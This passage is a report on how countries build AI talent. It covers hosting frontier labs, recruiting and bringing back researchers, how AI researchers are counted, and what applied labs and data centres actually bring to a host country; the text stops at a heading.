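# AI talent and national capacity: hosting frontier labs, attracting and bringing back researchers, and linking universities to the labs

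## Why skilled people count as part of a country's AI capacity

National AI capacity is what a country can do with advanced artificial intelligence (AI), given its people, computing power, energy, institutions and access to models. The most capable general-purpose models come from a few companies known as frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. More than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026), and most of them have no frontier lab. Governments have four main ways to gain people with first-hand knowledge of these models. They can host frontier labs and their training operations, recruit foreign researchers, attract returnees (people who come home after studying or working abroad), or arrange for students and academics to work with leading labs.

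Lists of what makes up a country's AI capacity differ in detail. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, puts investment, data, frontier models and compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run models) in the top tier. It places energy, infrastructure, industry, talent and public trust below them as enabling factors. This ranking probably understates the importance of skilled people. Chatham House also observes that countries with enough skilled staff to develop AI often gain little from it because they lack people to deploy and govern it.

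Counting a country's assets is a poor guide to what it can do. In *AI supply chain country report* (2026), Liu and Turobov at Cambridge linked companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but found only one such activity on Swiss soil. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position for its firms and four on its territory. Neither ownership nor location gives a government control by itself. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of the literature on AI sovereignty, adds that a regulator may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them.

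Chips and AI subscriptions are of little use without skilled people to put them to work. A hospital that subscribes to a language model, for example, needs people to choose one that can handle its records, adapt it to local forms and languages, test it for errors on the hospital's own cases, secure the patient data, and work out what broke when an update changes the answers. The supplier cannot do all of these jobs, if only because the hospital also needs to check the supplier.

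Skilled people can help a country judge whether to train its own AI model at all. Hugging Face, a company that distributes and builds open AI models, opens its guide *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) by asking whether the reader should train one. The guide describes a team that gets a hundred chips for three months, trains a model because it can, and finds half a year later that nobody uses it. It recommends spending a few days building on an existing open model first, and training from scratch only if prompting, tools and further training of that model fall short. This is useful advice for a government tempted by a national model, but applying it takes someone who has trained models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), on AI and cyber security, likewise considers copying frontier-scale systems neither feasible nor necessary for most countries. It treats talent as a separate layer of capability,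 costing millions per year, that covers the skills to operate and adapt systems and to judge new ones.

### Four groups of skilled people

"Talent" covers jobs that have little in common. Chatham House's *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race* (2025) includes researchers, developers, investors and users under the word. A division by task is more useful for judging policy:

- Researchers advance the models. They devise new designs and training methods.
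- Engineers train and run the models, and keep large clusters of chips working while they do it.
- Specialists apply AI in a field such as medicine, where they know which errors are harmless and which are dangerous.
- Officials buy AI systems for the state and regulate everybody else's.

Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough compute could now do the main training of a model like Llama 3, a large open model from Meta, with a few more people for each extra domain. If that is roughly right, a country may need very few people who can train a model but a great many who can use one well. Ray (2026) of the Atlantic Council in Washington, in *Building talent and institutional readiness*, calls the mid-career practitioners who turn models into working systems as strategically important as the researchers behind the breakthroughs. Ray also singles out government contracting officers,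 who need some grasp of AI to write sensible requirements, compare bids and hold contractors to their promises.

Policies sort themselves fairly cleanly by the group they reach.

| Policy | Group it mainly affects |
|---|---|
| Hosting a research lab, which develops new models or methods | Researchers and engineers |
| Hosting an applied lab, which helps customers use existing models | Engineers, and specialists among the customers |
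| Visas and fast-track permits for foreign experts | Researchers and engineers |
| Grants and posts for returnees | Researchers, some of whom found companies |
| University partnerships, including credits (free use of models or compute in place of money) | Students and academics, most of them future researchers or engineers |
| AI courses in community colleges and in non-computing degrees | Specialists |
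| Procurement training, and scholarships in return for government service | Officials |

The policies in the upper rows attract the most attention. The supply of specialists and officials depends mainly on education and civil-service reform, which announcements about frontier AI rarely mention, although a shortage of these people will affect a country's hospitals and ministries first.

### Tacit knowledge

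A country cannot download all the expertise needed to train and run AI models, because much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work beside others and cannot get from papers and manuals. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's 1966 formula, "we can know more than we can tell". *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) contrasts tacit knowledge with codifiable knowledge, the rules and procedures that fit into a book or database, and concludes that the expert's own time becomes the bottleneck.

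One example is a training run that went wrong at Hugging Face. The company was training SmolLM3, a small language model, on 384 Nvidia chips and planned to process 11 trillion tokens (fragments of words) in about a month. For two days the logs showed no sign of a problem, and the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, kept falling as it should. But at around one trillion tokens, the model scored worse on test questions than the team's previous model had at the same stage, even though the older model had little more than half as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The team could make this comparison only because it had kept intermediate copies of the older model.

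The team had already tested almost every other change between the two models. That left tensor parallelism, which splits a model's parameters across several chips. The older model had been too small to need it. Engineers trained a smaller model with and without the splitting, and the split version did worse. The cause was a random seed, the number that determines a network's random starting values. Each chip should have had a different seed, but all had the same one, so parts of the network started out correlated. The fix took a line or so of code. The team found the problem within a day of noticing the gap, then threw away the trillion tokens of training and started again.

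Anyone can now copy that repair. It is harder to copy the staff's suspicion that a model can be faulty even when its loss curve looks normal, or their habit of keeping old checkpoints (saved copies of a model in mid-training) in case they are needed. Their memory of past faults also helped. Earlier in the same project, the loss had looked noisier than usual, which reminded them of a data-shuffling fault they had tracked down years before. They checked and found that it had returned in a new form.

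Software has taken over some of this work. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in the United Arab Emirates, describes a monitor that reads the loss every half hour and restarts training from a recent checkpoint if the loss jumps. Late in the first phase of training the team's largest model, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run restarted from a checkpoint just before the jump and spiked again at almost the same place. Five of the six attempts that reached that point failed there. Going back about 3,500 steps got the run past it. Trouble recurred a little further on, and the run restarted from a single checkpoint more than forty times before a rollback to an earlier one got it through. The team chose not to program a limit on such loops, because repeated failure at one step is a sign that an engineer should look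 and decide how far to go back.

The decision calls for judgement partly because nobody fully understands these spikes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) notes that the common remedies treat different possible sources of instability without necessarily identifying the actual one. Over time, though, engineers do turn this judgement into procedure. *COPUS* (2026) reports that Google's engineers encountered about 20 spikes while training the PaLM model, and handled each by going back about 100 steps and skipping the batch of data that had triggered it. Newer systems roll back automatically for wide spikes but leave narrow ones, which recover on their own.

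So some tacit knowledge gets written down while new models create more of it. The K2 team has published its data, code and training logs, and language models may help experts put their know-how into words. A capable group with enough chips can learn a great deal from such material without meeting anyone from a frontier lab. It will learn faster with practice. Hugging Face calls training a learning-by-doing discipline and says a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model once a year. Experienced colleagues help too. Research cited in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* found that young engineers who sat near them got more feedback and later wrote better code, and that other employers were more likely to poach these engineers.

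### Spillovers and absorptive capacity

When one employer poaches another's staff, the country may benefit even though the employer that loses them is worse off. Economists call it a spillover when one organisation's investment benefits others who did not pay for it. Spillovers are a large part of the case for public money here, because taxpayers would have little reason to help if a lab and its staff kept the whole benefit of their work. Spillovers can also lead to underinvestment. Whoever pays tends to ignore the gains that go to others, and so may stop spending when further spending would still return more to the country than it costs.

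People changing jobs are one of the main ways knowledge spreads. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reviews older studies in which knowledge followed inventors from job to job and stayed highly local, and others in which firms gained technical know-how by recruiting engineers from rivals that knew more. The knowledge may need adapting to the new employer, since, as *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) points out, firms rarely write down how their own workflows and data affect what AI can do for them. Job moves can also do harm. A newly arrived frontier lab can use its wealth to outbid local firms, universities or public bodies for their staff, an effect known as crowding out.

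Whether people or organisations gain from available knowledge depends on their ability to use it. In *Absorptive Capacity*, the American management scholars Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. They drew partly on psychology research in which students who had first learned the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Firms build up such background knowledge mostly as a by-product of their own research. Research therefore produces its own results and also helps firms understand other people's, and the second benefit grows as the outside knowledge gets harder to learn.

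This capacity is hard to build, which is discouraging for talent policy. It takes intense and sustained effort, and brief exposure to a subject is not enough. One well-informed expert is not enough either, because colleagues must know enough to understand what the expert tells them. A firm also cannot get the capacity just by hiring, because newcomers need time to learn its routines and problems, which are partly tacit. In the extreme case, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout", a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field no longer recognises the signals that it should start again, and catching up costs more the longer it waits.

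This theory was originally about firms. *Who Can Change Course?* applies it to the debate on AI sovereignty, but a country has no manager who can rotate staff between its hospitals and its start-ups, and many of the organisations that would have to share knowledge are competitors. Lockout should also be less permanent for a country than for a firm, because new people keep arriving, including people who once left.

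### Brain drain and brain circulation

The older argument about such people concerns brain drain, the idea that when skilled workers emigrate, their home country loses what the destination gains. Saxenian (2002) replied in *Brain Circulation* that in some regions this loss was giving way to movement in both directions. Miin Wu left Taiwan in the 1970s, took a doctorate at Stanford, worked for more than a decade in Silicon Valley's chip industry and went home to found Macronix in 1989. The company grew to some 2,800 employees, kept a design centre in California and recruited managers there. Wu returned only after Taiwan's economy had improved dramatically, so his return was in part a result of growth. The dispute depends on the difference between talent flow, the number of specialists entering or leaving over a period, and talent stock, the number in the country at one time, since a country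 can lose people and still end up with more. *Brain drain or brain gain?* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the studies best able to identify cause and effect and found that this often happens. When the United States offered more visas to Filipino nurses, nine new nurses qualified in the Philippines for each one who left. That result depended on nursing schools that could expand quickly, and the same review reports that departures can hurt firms and science at home in the short term. Doctoral training in AI takes years and needs supervisors who are themselves scarce, so a gain that large is unlikely in AI.

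### From contact to deployment

Policies on AI talent assume that contact with frontier work gives people expertise, that those people stay in the country and move among its companies, universities and public bodies, and that their knowledge helps organisations choose and use AI systems better. Any one of these assumptions can fail even if the others hold.

Contact with AI labs may produce little expertise, as when a student spends only a few weeks at a lab or an office employs local staff who never work on a training run. People may also gain expertise and then leave. The usual measure of this is the retention rate, the share of researchers educated in a country who go on to work there, but graduates are not the only people who leave. Ray reports that the US government recruited two hundred AI experts from the private sector in 2024, and that many had left by the end of 2025, after a round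 of downsizing.

Britain's experience with DeepMind is harder to classify because the expertise partly stayed in the country, but under foreign ownership, and circulated less than it might have. British research helped the company develop, and Google bought it in 2014 for around $500 million. Chatham House blames the sale for a steady movement of AI professionals to the United States and, within Britain, out of the universities. But the company is still in London, where it helps to attract others.

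AI deployment can fall short even in a country with many experts. Chatham House warns that too much emphasis on research can get in the way of effective use. A ministry gains little from a famous laboratory nearby if its buyers cannot tell a good bid from a bad one. Conversely, a firm with no contact with frontier research can buy a good product and use it well, so wide use of AI in a country is weak evidence that its talent policy worked.

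## How AI researchers are counted and where they work

Governments and journalists usually judge talent policy by counting researchers. Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so analysts count them using public records such as conference papers, online career profiles and patents. The totals depend heavily on which records they use. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), cites a count by the data company Digital Science of 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, puts the number of AI authors and inventors in the United States at 220,520, nearly sixteen times Digital Science's figure for the country.

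### Papers, profiles and patents

The best-known counts of AI researchers are based on conference papers. MacroPolo (2019), a think tank that closed in 2025, used papers accepted at the 2018 meeting of NeurIPS, a large and selective machine-learning conference. It recorded where each author earned a first degree, which it treated as their country of origin, where they went to graduate school, and where they then worked or studied. Counting authors by their current country gives each country's talent stock, and comparing that country with their country of origin shows who has moved. The method includes doctoral students, and a plain count gives a paper's eighth author the same weight as its first. It misses researchers who publish elsewhere or not at all, most of the engineers who maintain training runs, and nearly all the doctors and officials who use or buy AI.

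Counts based on professional profiles include many of the engineers. In *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), a brief from the European think tank interface, Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni started with a commercial database of 616 million working people and identified about 1.6 million with technical AI backgrounds. They then used a language model to sort these people into three tiers based on their profiles: people who know about AI but work in non-technical or neighbouring jobs, software and data professionals, and AI researchers and engineers. The model was right on 80% of a set of 100 hand-classified profiles. The method misses anyone without a public profile, and its coverage of China is so limited that interface excludes the country from its main analysis.

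A broader count combines several kinds of output. The AI Index takes its talent figures from Zeki, a data company that identifies people through research, data repositories and new models. Stanford HAI describes them as the authors and inventors behind the world's AI papers and patents. This method includes people in industry who have never spoken at a conference, but misses those whose work stays inside a company. Zeki's data also exclude China. Databases of papers alone can be just as large. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 350,000 AI scientists and five million papers.

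Linking publication records to career profiles leaves many researchers out. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) tried to match almost 900,000 people who had written computer-science papers to career profiles by name and affiliation. They made about 276,600 matches and could use roughly 150,000 of them. About 45% of the people in those usable matches had lived or worked in the United States. China accounted for 6% at most, even though it publishes more AI research than any other country.

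### The Carnegie study

The most recent large count of conference authors is *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which the Carnegie Endowment's China centre published in September 2026 to continue MacroPolo's series. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025, and the study traced more than 10,000 of those authors.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of researchers working in China | 27% | 41% |
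| Share working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Share with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Share of those with a Chinese first degree who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| People with Chinese first degrees working in the US, for each person with a US first degree working in China | 46 | 30 |
| Institution with the most researchers | Google | Peking University |

Carnegie's retention rate, based on the country of a researcher's first degree, was 89% for the United States, 77% for South Korea, 69% for China and 60% for Europe. The rate counts people who never left together with those who returned from abroad, so it cannot show how many returned. 이 (2026) reports in *최상위 AI 인재, 美보다 中 택했다… 한국은 4위로 부상* that South Korea ranked fourth by number of researchers working there. KAIST, a South Korean technical university, rose twelve places to third among institutions, and two Singaporean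 universities entered the top twenty.

NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), and more than twice as many in 2025. Unless the average paper had far more authors in 2022, the number of NeurIPS authors in the United States grew over those three years, perhaps by more than half, even though the country's share fell. China's number grew much faster.

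The larger conference also makes it harder to call all these researchers elite. Carnegie compares them to the Navy Seals, but a group of 25,677 is too large for that comparison to fit well. MacroPolo treated NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20% of researchers because the conference accepted about a fifth to a quarter of papers, but a paper's chance of acceptance is a poor measure of its authors' rank in the field. The choice of cutoff can also change the results. For the 2018 conference, MacroPolo credited Chinese-born researchers with about 9% of the most elite work but about 25% of a broader upper tier.

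Carnegie's sample may also be unrepresentative. Earlier editions used a small random sample, but *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) explains that this one used career histories that researchers report themselves on OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions. The study covered only authors with full histories there, who may differ from the 60% it left out. The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors, and found that 51% had started in China, against Carnegie's 57%. MacroPolo's figure for 2022 was 47%. China is clearly the largest source of NeurIPS authors on either count, but its share has grown since 2022 by about four points on The Economist's count and about ten on Carnegie's.

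### How China can have more researchers and still lose them

Carnegie reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These numbers look odd beside China's larger stock. The explanation lies in how many people each country starts with. 凤凰网 gives the exact size of the sample, 10,280, and The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the shares to a decimal place, which is enough to work out approximate numbers of people:

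| Researchers in the sample | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Took a first degree there | 5,900 | 1,370 |
| Of these, now work elsewhere | 1,830 | 150 |
| Came from elsewhere to work there | 100 | 2,300 |
| Work there now | 4,170 | 3,520 |

China loses about 1,830 researchers and gains only about 100, despite the new visa for scientists and large research grants that The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes. It still ends up with more researchers than the United States because it started with more than four times as many. Nearly two-thirds of the researchers in the United States took their first degree abroad, compared with almost none in China.

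Carnegie's "net flow" is the number of people working in a country minus the number who took a first degree there, so someone who moved in 2009 counts as much as someone who moved last year. A country could therefore still show a net loss years after people stopped leaving.

The 30-to-1 ratio partly reflects how many more researchers China has. Even if researchers from both countries were equally inclined to move, China would send more people to the United States than it received. After adjusting for this, someone with a Chinese first degree was still about seven times as likely to be working in the United States as someone with an American first degree was to be working in China. American employers clearly remain attractive to Chinese researchers.

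The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. KrASIA, an Asian business news site, reports that of the 100 Chinese researchers in the sample who were at American organisations in 2019, 87 were still in the United States in 2025, ten had returned to China and three had moved elsewhere. So there was no mass return among established researchers. Most of China's growth in AI talent probably came from younger people who stayed in China after their studies or returned soon after studying abroad.

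### Other counts

The AI Index reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. More still arrive than leave, but the net gain fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These figures are rolling averages and appear to be people per month, which would put the net gain for 2025 at about 300, compared with a total of 220,520 in the country. Arrivals can therefore fall sharply without much immediate effect on the total. The effect would come later, as people retired or left and fewer newcomers replaced them. Part of the latest fall may also reflect a delay in the data, since a move doesn't show up until the migrant next publishes a paper or updates a profile.

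Small countries rank higher when AI researchers are counted per capita. In the AI Index, Switzerland has 110.5 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants and Singapore has 109.5, compared with 64.8 in the United States. Interface ranks Singapore first in the world, but its figure is much higher, at 694 per 100,000, because it includes software staff and people who only know something about AI. The AI Index figure for Singapore represents about 6,600 people, so one large employer could visibly change it.

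In Europe, Pal and colleagues see Germany and the Netherlands pulling ahead. Germany has more than 17,000 AI researchers and engineers and ranks fifth in the world, excluding China, for AI workers of all kinds. The Netherlands has the highest concentration of researchers and engineers in the European Union, with 2.46 per 1,000 inhabitants in Amsterdam, compared with 3.34 in San Francisco. Ireland has the most AI workers per head in Europe when all three tiers are counted. France has fallen in the rankings, and French visas for salaried workers, including those in technology, fell by 15.9% in 2025. For the first time in the period interface covers, more AI workers are moving from the United States to Europe than the other way.

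The share of Finland's AI workers who trained in Finland rose from 50.2% to 59.1% between April 2024 and September 2025. In Germany, the domestically trained share rose from 46% to 49.8%. Pal and colleagues at Interface suggest that investment in AI education explains the increases. But seventeen months is a short time for new courses to change a national workforce, and the share would also rise if foreign-trained workers left.

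### Why the sources seem to disagree

Carnegie and interface report opposite trends for Chinese-trained people in American AI, but could both be right because they count different groups. Carnegie found that the share of US-based researchers with a Chinese first degree rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Interface found that Chinese-trained people fell from 10.6% to 7.7% of the American AI workforce in about a year and a half. Carnegie counts authors at a research conference, whereas most of the people interface counts write software, analyse data or work alongside those who do. Interface also found that Indian-trained workers, who are especially numerous in software, rose from 15.6% to 19.0% of the same workforce, while Carnegie reports a decline in India's share of top talent.

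The same difference helps explain Europe's mixed results. ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of Carnegie's list of top institutions, and Europe's retention rate is well below America's, but Carnegie also found Europe slightly more attractive as a place to work than in 2022. A region can lose many of the researchers it trains and still recruit engineers. A net movement of workers from the United States to Europe is also consistent with the AI Index's finding of an overall American gain, since the United States may be gaining more from other countries than it loses to Europe. India had the largest net outflow in the AI Index data.

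South Korea ranks fourth in the Carnegie study, but the AI Index counts only about 5,960 authors and inventors there, an eighth of Germany's total and fewer than Singapore's. Differences in definition seem unlikely to explain a gap this large. Zeki's data may cover South Korea poorly, and the South Korean government could be wrongly alarmed about the country's position if it relied on them.

### How far the counts can be trusted

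Most of these migration studies treat the country of a researcher's first degree as their country of origin. This works well for India, where under 0.5% of undergraduates are foreign, and for the United States, where 4% are. It works less well for Britain, at 18%, or for Australia and New Zealand, at up to 28%. A Malaysian who studies in Manchester and then takes a job in Kuala Lumpur is counted as a British emigrant. Because of such cases, Europe probably keeps somewhat more of its own researchers than Carnegie's figure of 60%.

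Doctoral students also complicate measures of retention. MacroPolo's original study placed authors wherever they studied or worked, and Carnegie says it kept the earlier editions' method. If that rule still applies, a second-year doctoral student in Beijing counts as retained by China, even though the student may later take a job in California. Measured retention will then rise when a conference attracts more students, even if nobody's plans have changed.

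Relying on one conference seems a smaller worry, at least for ranking countries. In an analysis of more than 5,000 papers at ICLR, another leading AI conference, mainland China accounted for about 44% of the total among the top fifty institutions, as The Star's *'Basically a Chinese racket'* (2026) reports. Chinese universities took the first four places. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* adds that in 2025 more NeurIPS papers had lead authors in China than in either America or Europe, which means that long lists of minor co-authors do not explain China's position. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), in *From Beijing to San Francisco*, examined every accepted NeurIPS paper and identified Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the main hubs. But NeurIPS and ICLR draw on much the same community, and neither is a good source for counting people who build chips or run data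 centres.

The most serious gap in conference counts concerns the frontier labs. Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers who joined six large technology companies with others who took tenure-track university posts. Five years after the move, those at the companies were publishing about 57% fewer papers, and about 46% fewer on AI. The study also compared researchers whose papers ICLR accepted with similar researchers whose papers it rejected. It estimated that acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the companies by 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. A conference count therefore tends to include researchers shortly before a big company hires them and to miss many of them afterwards. Some keep publishing, and the study found that those who moved produced more high-impact AI papers than before. However, its data end in 2023, and the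 leading companies have since become more secretive. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training data of several of their largest models.

Peking University has replaced Google as the top institution in the ranking. Google may have fallen because it employs fewer leading researchers or because it lets them publish less, and authorship data cannot distinguish the two. The count may also include students, which would favor universities. Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models that the AI Index lists for 2025, and universities working alone produced one. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to where people learn to train frontier models.

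China leads the United States by about 660 people in the Carnegie sample, or about 1,600 when scaled up to the whole conference. The lead would disappear if American labs employed that many more unpublished researchers of the same standard than Chinese labs do. This is quite possible, but nobody has counted them. Staff lists give limited and inconsistent evidence. 凤凰网 cites an analysis by The Economist in which 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university, and a leaked list in which half the first members of Meta's superintelligence lab came from China. In the 2022 NeurIPS data, 38% of researchers at American organisations had a Chinese degree.

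None of these methods measures skill in deploying AI. Interface's lower tiers come closest because they include people who build ordinary software and data systems, but they record jobs and interests, not ability. By this count, Bengaluru, India, has over 207,000 AI professionals, more than twice as many as any American city. In the United Arab Emirates, the number of LinkedIn members who list AI skills grew eightyfold between 2016 and 2025, but this is better evidence that listing those skills became fashionable than that more people have them. Nurses who use AI well and officials who buy it well probably don't appear in any of the data. A government would have to ask its hospitals and ministries whether they have enough of these people.

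## What a frontier lab actually places in a host country

When a frontier lab opens an office abroad, all its technical staff may be counted in the country's AI workforce, whether they design models or connect them to a bank's software. Hosting an AI company can mean having its sales office, an applied lab, a research lab, a data centre, a training run or its headquarters. A country can have any one of these without the others, and which it has largely determines what its people learn.

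| What the country hosts | Local jobs | What those staff learn | What usually stays at head office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales office | Sales, support, legal and policy staff | What customers want and what the products can do | Model development, product decisions |
| Applied lab | Engineers who work with customers | How to fit existing models into an organisation and test them there | Training methods, research on new models |
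| Research lab | Researchers and research engineers | New methods, failed experiments, sometimes unreleased models | Company strategy, the final say on compute and releases |
| Data centre | Technicians, electricians, security guards | Power, cooling, networks, hardware repair | Model code, training data, control of the finished model |
| Training run | Usually none beyond the data centre's own staff | Little about the model | Design, launch and monitoring of the run |
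| Headquarters | Executives, lawyers, often the largest research group | How the company decides what to train, release and sell | Nothing, though branches abroad may do some of the research |

Companies use words like "headquarters" loosely. OpenAI calls its Dublin office its European headquarters, but its leaders in San Francisco decide which models to train and when to release them.

### Applied labs in Singapore and Dublin

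OpenAI's lab in Singapore is the easiest to examine because the government published an outline of the deal, *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2026). In May 2026 the company promised more than S$300 million (about US$235 million) and more than 200 technical jobs over the next few years. Many of the recruits will be forward-deployed engineers, who work inside a customer's organisation and build systems with the lab's existing models. They will concentrate on public services, finance, healthcare and digital infrastructure.

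An engineer who spends six months at a hospital in this way learns to fit, test and maintain a model, skills that hospitals badly need. But the engineer can do the job well without knowing how OpenAI trained the model, and nothing in the published terms suggests that the company will train frontier models in Singapore. The Next Web's *OpenAI plants its first overseas applied-AI lab in Singapore* describes the lab as a deployment and partnerships unit. It also argues that Singapore's market is too small to justify 200 staff, so the engineers will probably serve customers in neighbouring countries such as Indonesia and Vietnam too. If so, Singapore's hospitals and ministries will get only part of their time.

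OpenAI's S$300 million commitment could be little more than the lab's own payroll. If each employee cost S$300,000 a year, 200 of them would use up the whole sum in five years. Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB) notes that OpenAI gave no timeframe for the money, and the company has not disclosed the split between running costs and investment.

Singapore did obtain some promises that would benefit people outside the company. OpenAI will run a bootcamp to train mid-career software engineers in deployment work, hold workshops and teachers' hackathons, give technology workers access to its coding tool Codex, and form research partnerships with the education sector. The bootcamp looks the most useful of these, since its graduates could work for a local bank or hospital. The ministry published a target for jobs but none for bootcamp places or research projects. A memorandum of understanding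 is also normally a statement of intent, so Singapore may have little recourse if the training is inadequate.

OpenAI is opening a similar lab in Dublin but has published fewer terms for it and no spending figure. In October 2026 it announced 200 more jobs there, on top of the 250 announced in July and a current staff of more than 120 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab*). The new jobs are in forward-deployed, solutions and privacy engineering, sales, and user operations. The lab will help customers build on OpenAI's existing models and will not do research.

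Ireland, unlike Singapore, gains the leading role in regulating how OpenAI handles personal data in the European Union. It has this role because its Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Irish company as the firm's single EU establishment in February 2024. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled a €15 million Italian fine against OpenAI because the Italian regulator had lost its authority over the case. To keep this status, the Dublin office has to make real decisions about how OpenAI processes personal data. Some of its staff must therefore understand parts of OpenAI's systems that a sales team would never see, and Irish officials have the powers and a good reason to learn about them too.

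### Research in London

London has had a research lab for much longer. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind there in 2010, and its researchers later developed AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. People in such a lab choose the problems, design the experiments and see the failures that are never published. Short of a headquarters, a research lab gives a country the most people who know from experience how frontier models are made, but it does not give the country control of those models, as Britain found after Google bought DeepMind.

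The American labs are now expanding nearby. Constantin (2026) reports in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* that Anthropic has taken space for 800 people, roughly four times its London staff, in the Knowledge Quarter, a district around King's Cross. OpenAI has opened its first permanent British office, and Google is moving teams into a new eleven-storey building. AI firms signed for 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, more than two and a half times the total for 2025.

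The effect of Anthropic's London office on British expertise depends heavily on whether it houses researchers, sales staff or a mixture, which the number of desks doesn't show. A more useful number would be how many of the London staff can start experiments on the company's main computers or work with models before release. British officials could ask for that number when a company wants help with planning or visas.

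The labs are expanding in London partly to hire researchers whom DeepMind and British universities have already trained. A property executive quoted by Constantin says the city's attraction is "all about talent". In the short run, the labs will mostly hire these researchers away from other employers, at the expense of local start-ups. A country with few researchers can probably attract an applied lab if it has enough customers, but it will struggle to attract a research lab even with cheap offices and tax breaks.

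### Data centres and training runs

When a company trains a model in a country, that country usually learns very little about how to train models, because the people who run the training are somewhere else.

Researchers run many smaller experiments to choose the model's design, data and settings. Engineers then test the code on a few machines and submit the full job over a network to a scheduler, a program that shares out work among the chips. From another continent, they can follow the job's logs and correct faults by changing the code or returning to an earlier checkpoint. The repairs at Hugging Face and the K2 Team described earlier were made this way, without anyone handling the chips.

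Heather West, a technology analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media (2026) that the location of training matters little because a company starts the job and "the computer chugs at it" until the model is ready. The K2 team's forty-odd restarts suggest that training needs more attention than this implies, but West is right about location. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) also finds training much less tied to a place than inference, the work of running a finished model to answer users' requests, which is quicker when the chips are near the users. American labs already separate their researchers from their chips within the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, but OpenAI has a very large cluster in Abilene, Texas, and Anthropic uses one that Amazon built in New Carlisle,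 Indiana.

Staff at the site replace failed chips and cables, maintain the power and cooling, and guard the building. This is skilled work on a dense AI cluster, and a country that wants to build more data centres will benefit from people who have done it. But technicians don't need to know which model is running, and the lab has good reason not to tell them. Brookings lists insiders among the people who might steal a model's weights (the numbers set during training) or its owner's private software from an overseas site.

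If local researchers could run their own training jobs on some of a data centre's chips, they would get the repeated practice that builds tacit knowledge, even if nobody from a frontier lab ever visited. A government that wants expertise from a data centre should therefore ask for computing time before it asks for jobs.

#### How many permanent jobs

Data centres employ few people once they are built. The best official figures come from Virginia, which has a very large data-centre industry. JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission, reported in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot data centre may have about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. Construction employs about 1,500 people at its peak, but each building takes only 12 to 18 months. The estimates came from the companies, which have no obvious reason to understate them.

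George Mason University (2026) uses the commission's work to attribute about 74,000 jobs in Virginia to the industry, of which about 59,000 are temporary construction jobs and 15,000 are permanent jobs in operations. Food & Water Watch's *New Research Debunks Data Center Industry Job Claims* (2026) puts permanent data-centre jobs in the entire United States as low as 23,000. The organisation campaigns against the industry, and its figure is hard to reconcile with George Mason's, since Virginia alone would then have almost two-thirds of the national total. The Virginia figure may include jobs at suppliers. Both permanent-job figures are small for an industry of this size.

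These figures are for data centres in general. AI sites can be far larger and may need more staff, but a separate Brookings study finds that the permanent workforce promised for large projects is often only dozens to a few hundred people. It also estimates that Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centres cost $1.6 billion in the 2025 financial year. That is more than $100,000 per job that year, counting only the 15,000 operations jobs, and some of the data centres would probably have come without the exemption.

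Trinidad and Tobago, a country of 1.5 million people, signed agreements with American technology companies in July 2026, and the announcement promised more than 5,000 jobs. At Virginia's staffing levels, 5,000 permanent jobs would require about a hundred large buildings. Most of the promised jobs would presumably be in construction or in businesses that officials hope will follow.

#### What a host could ask for

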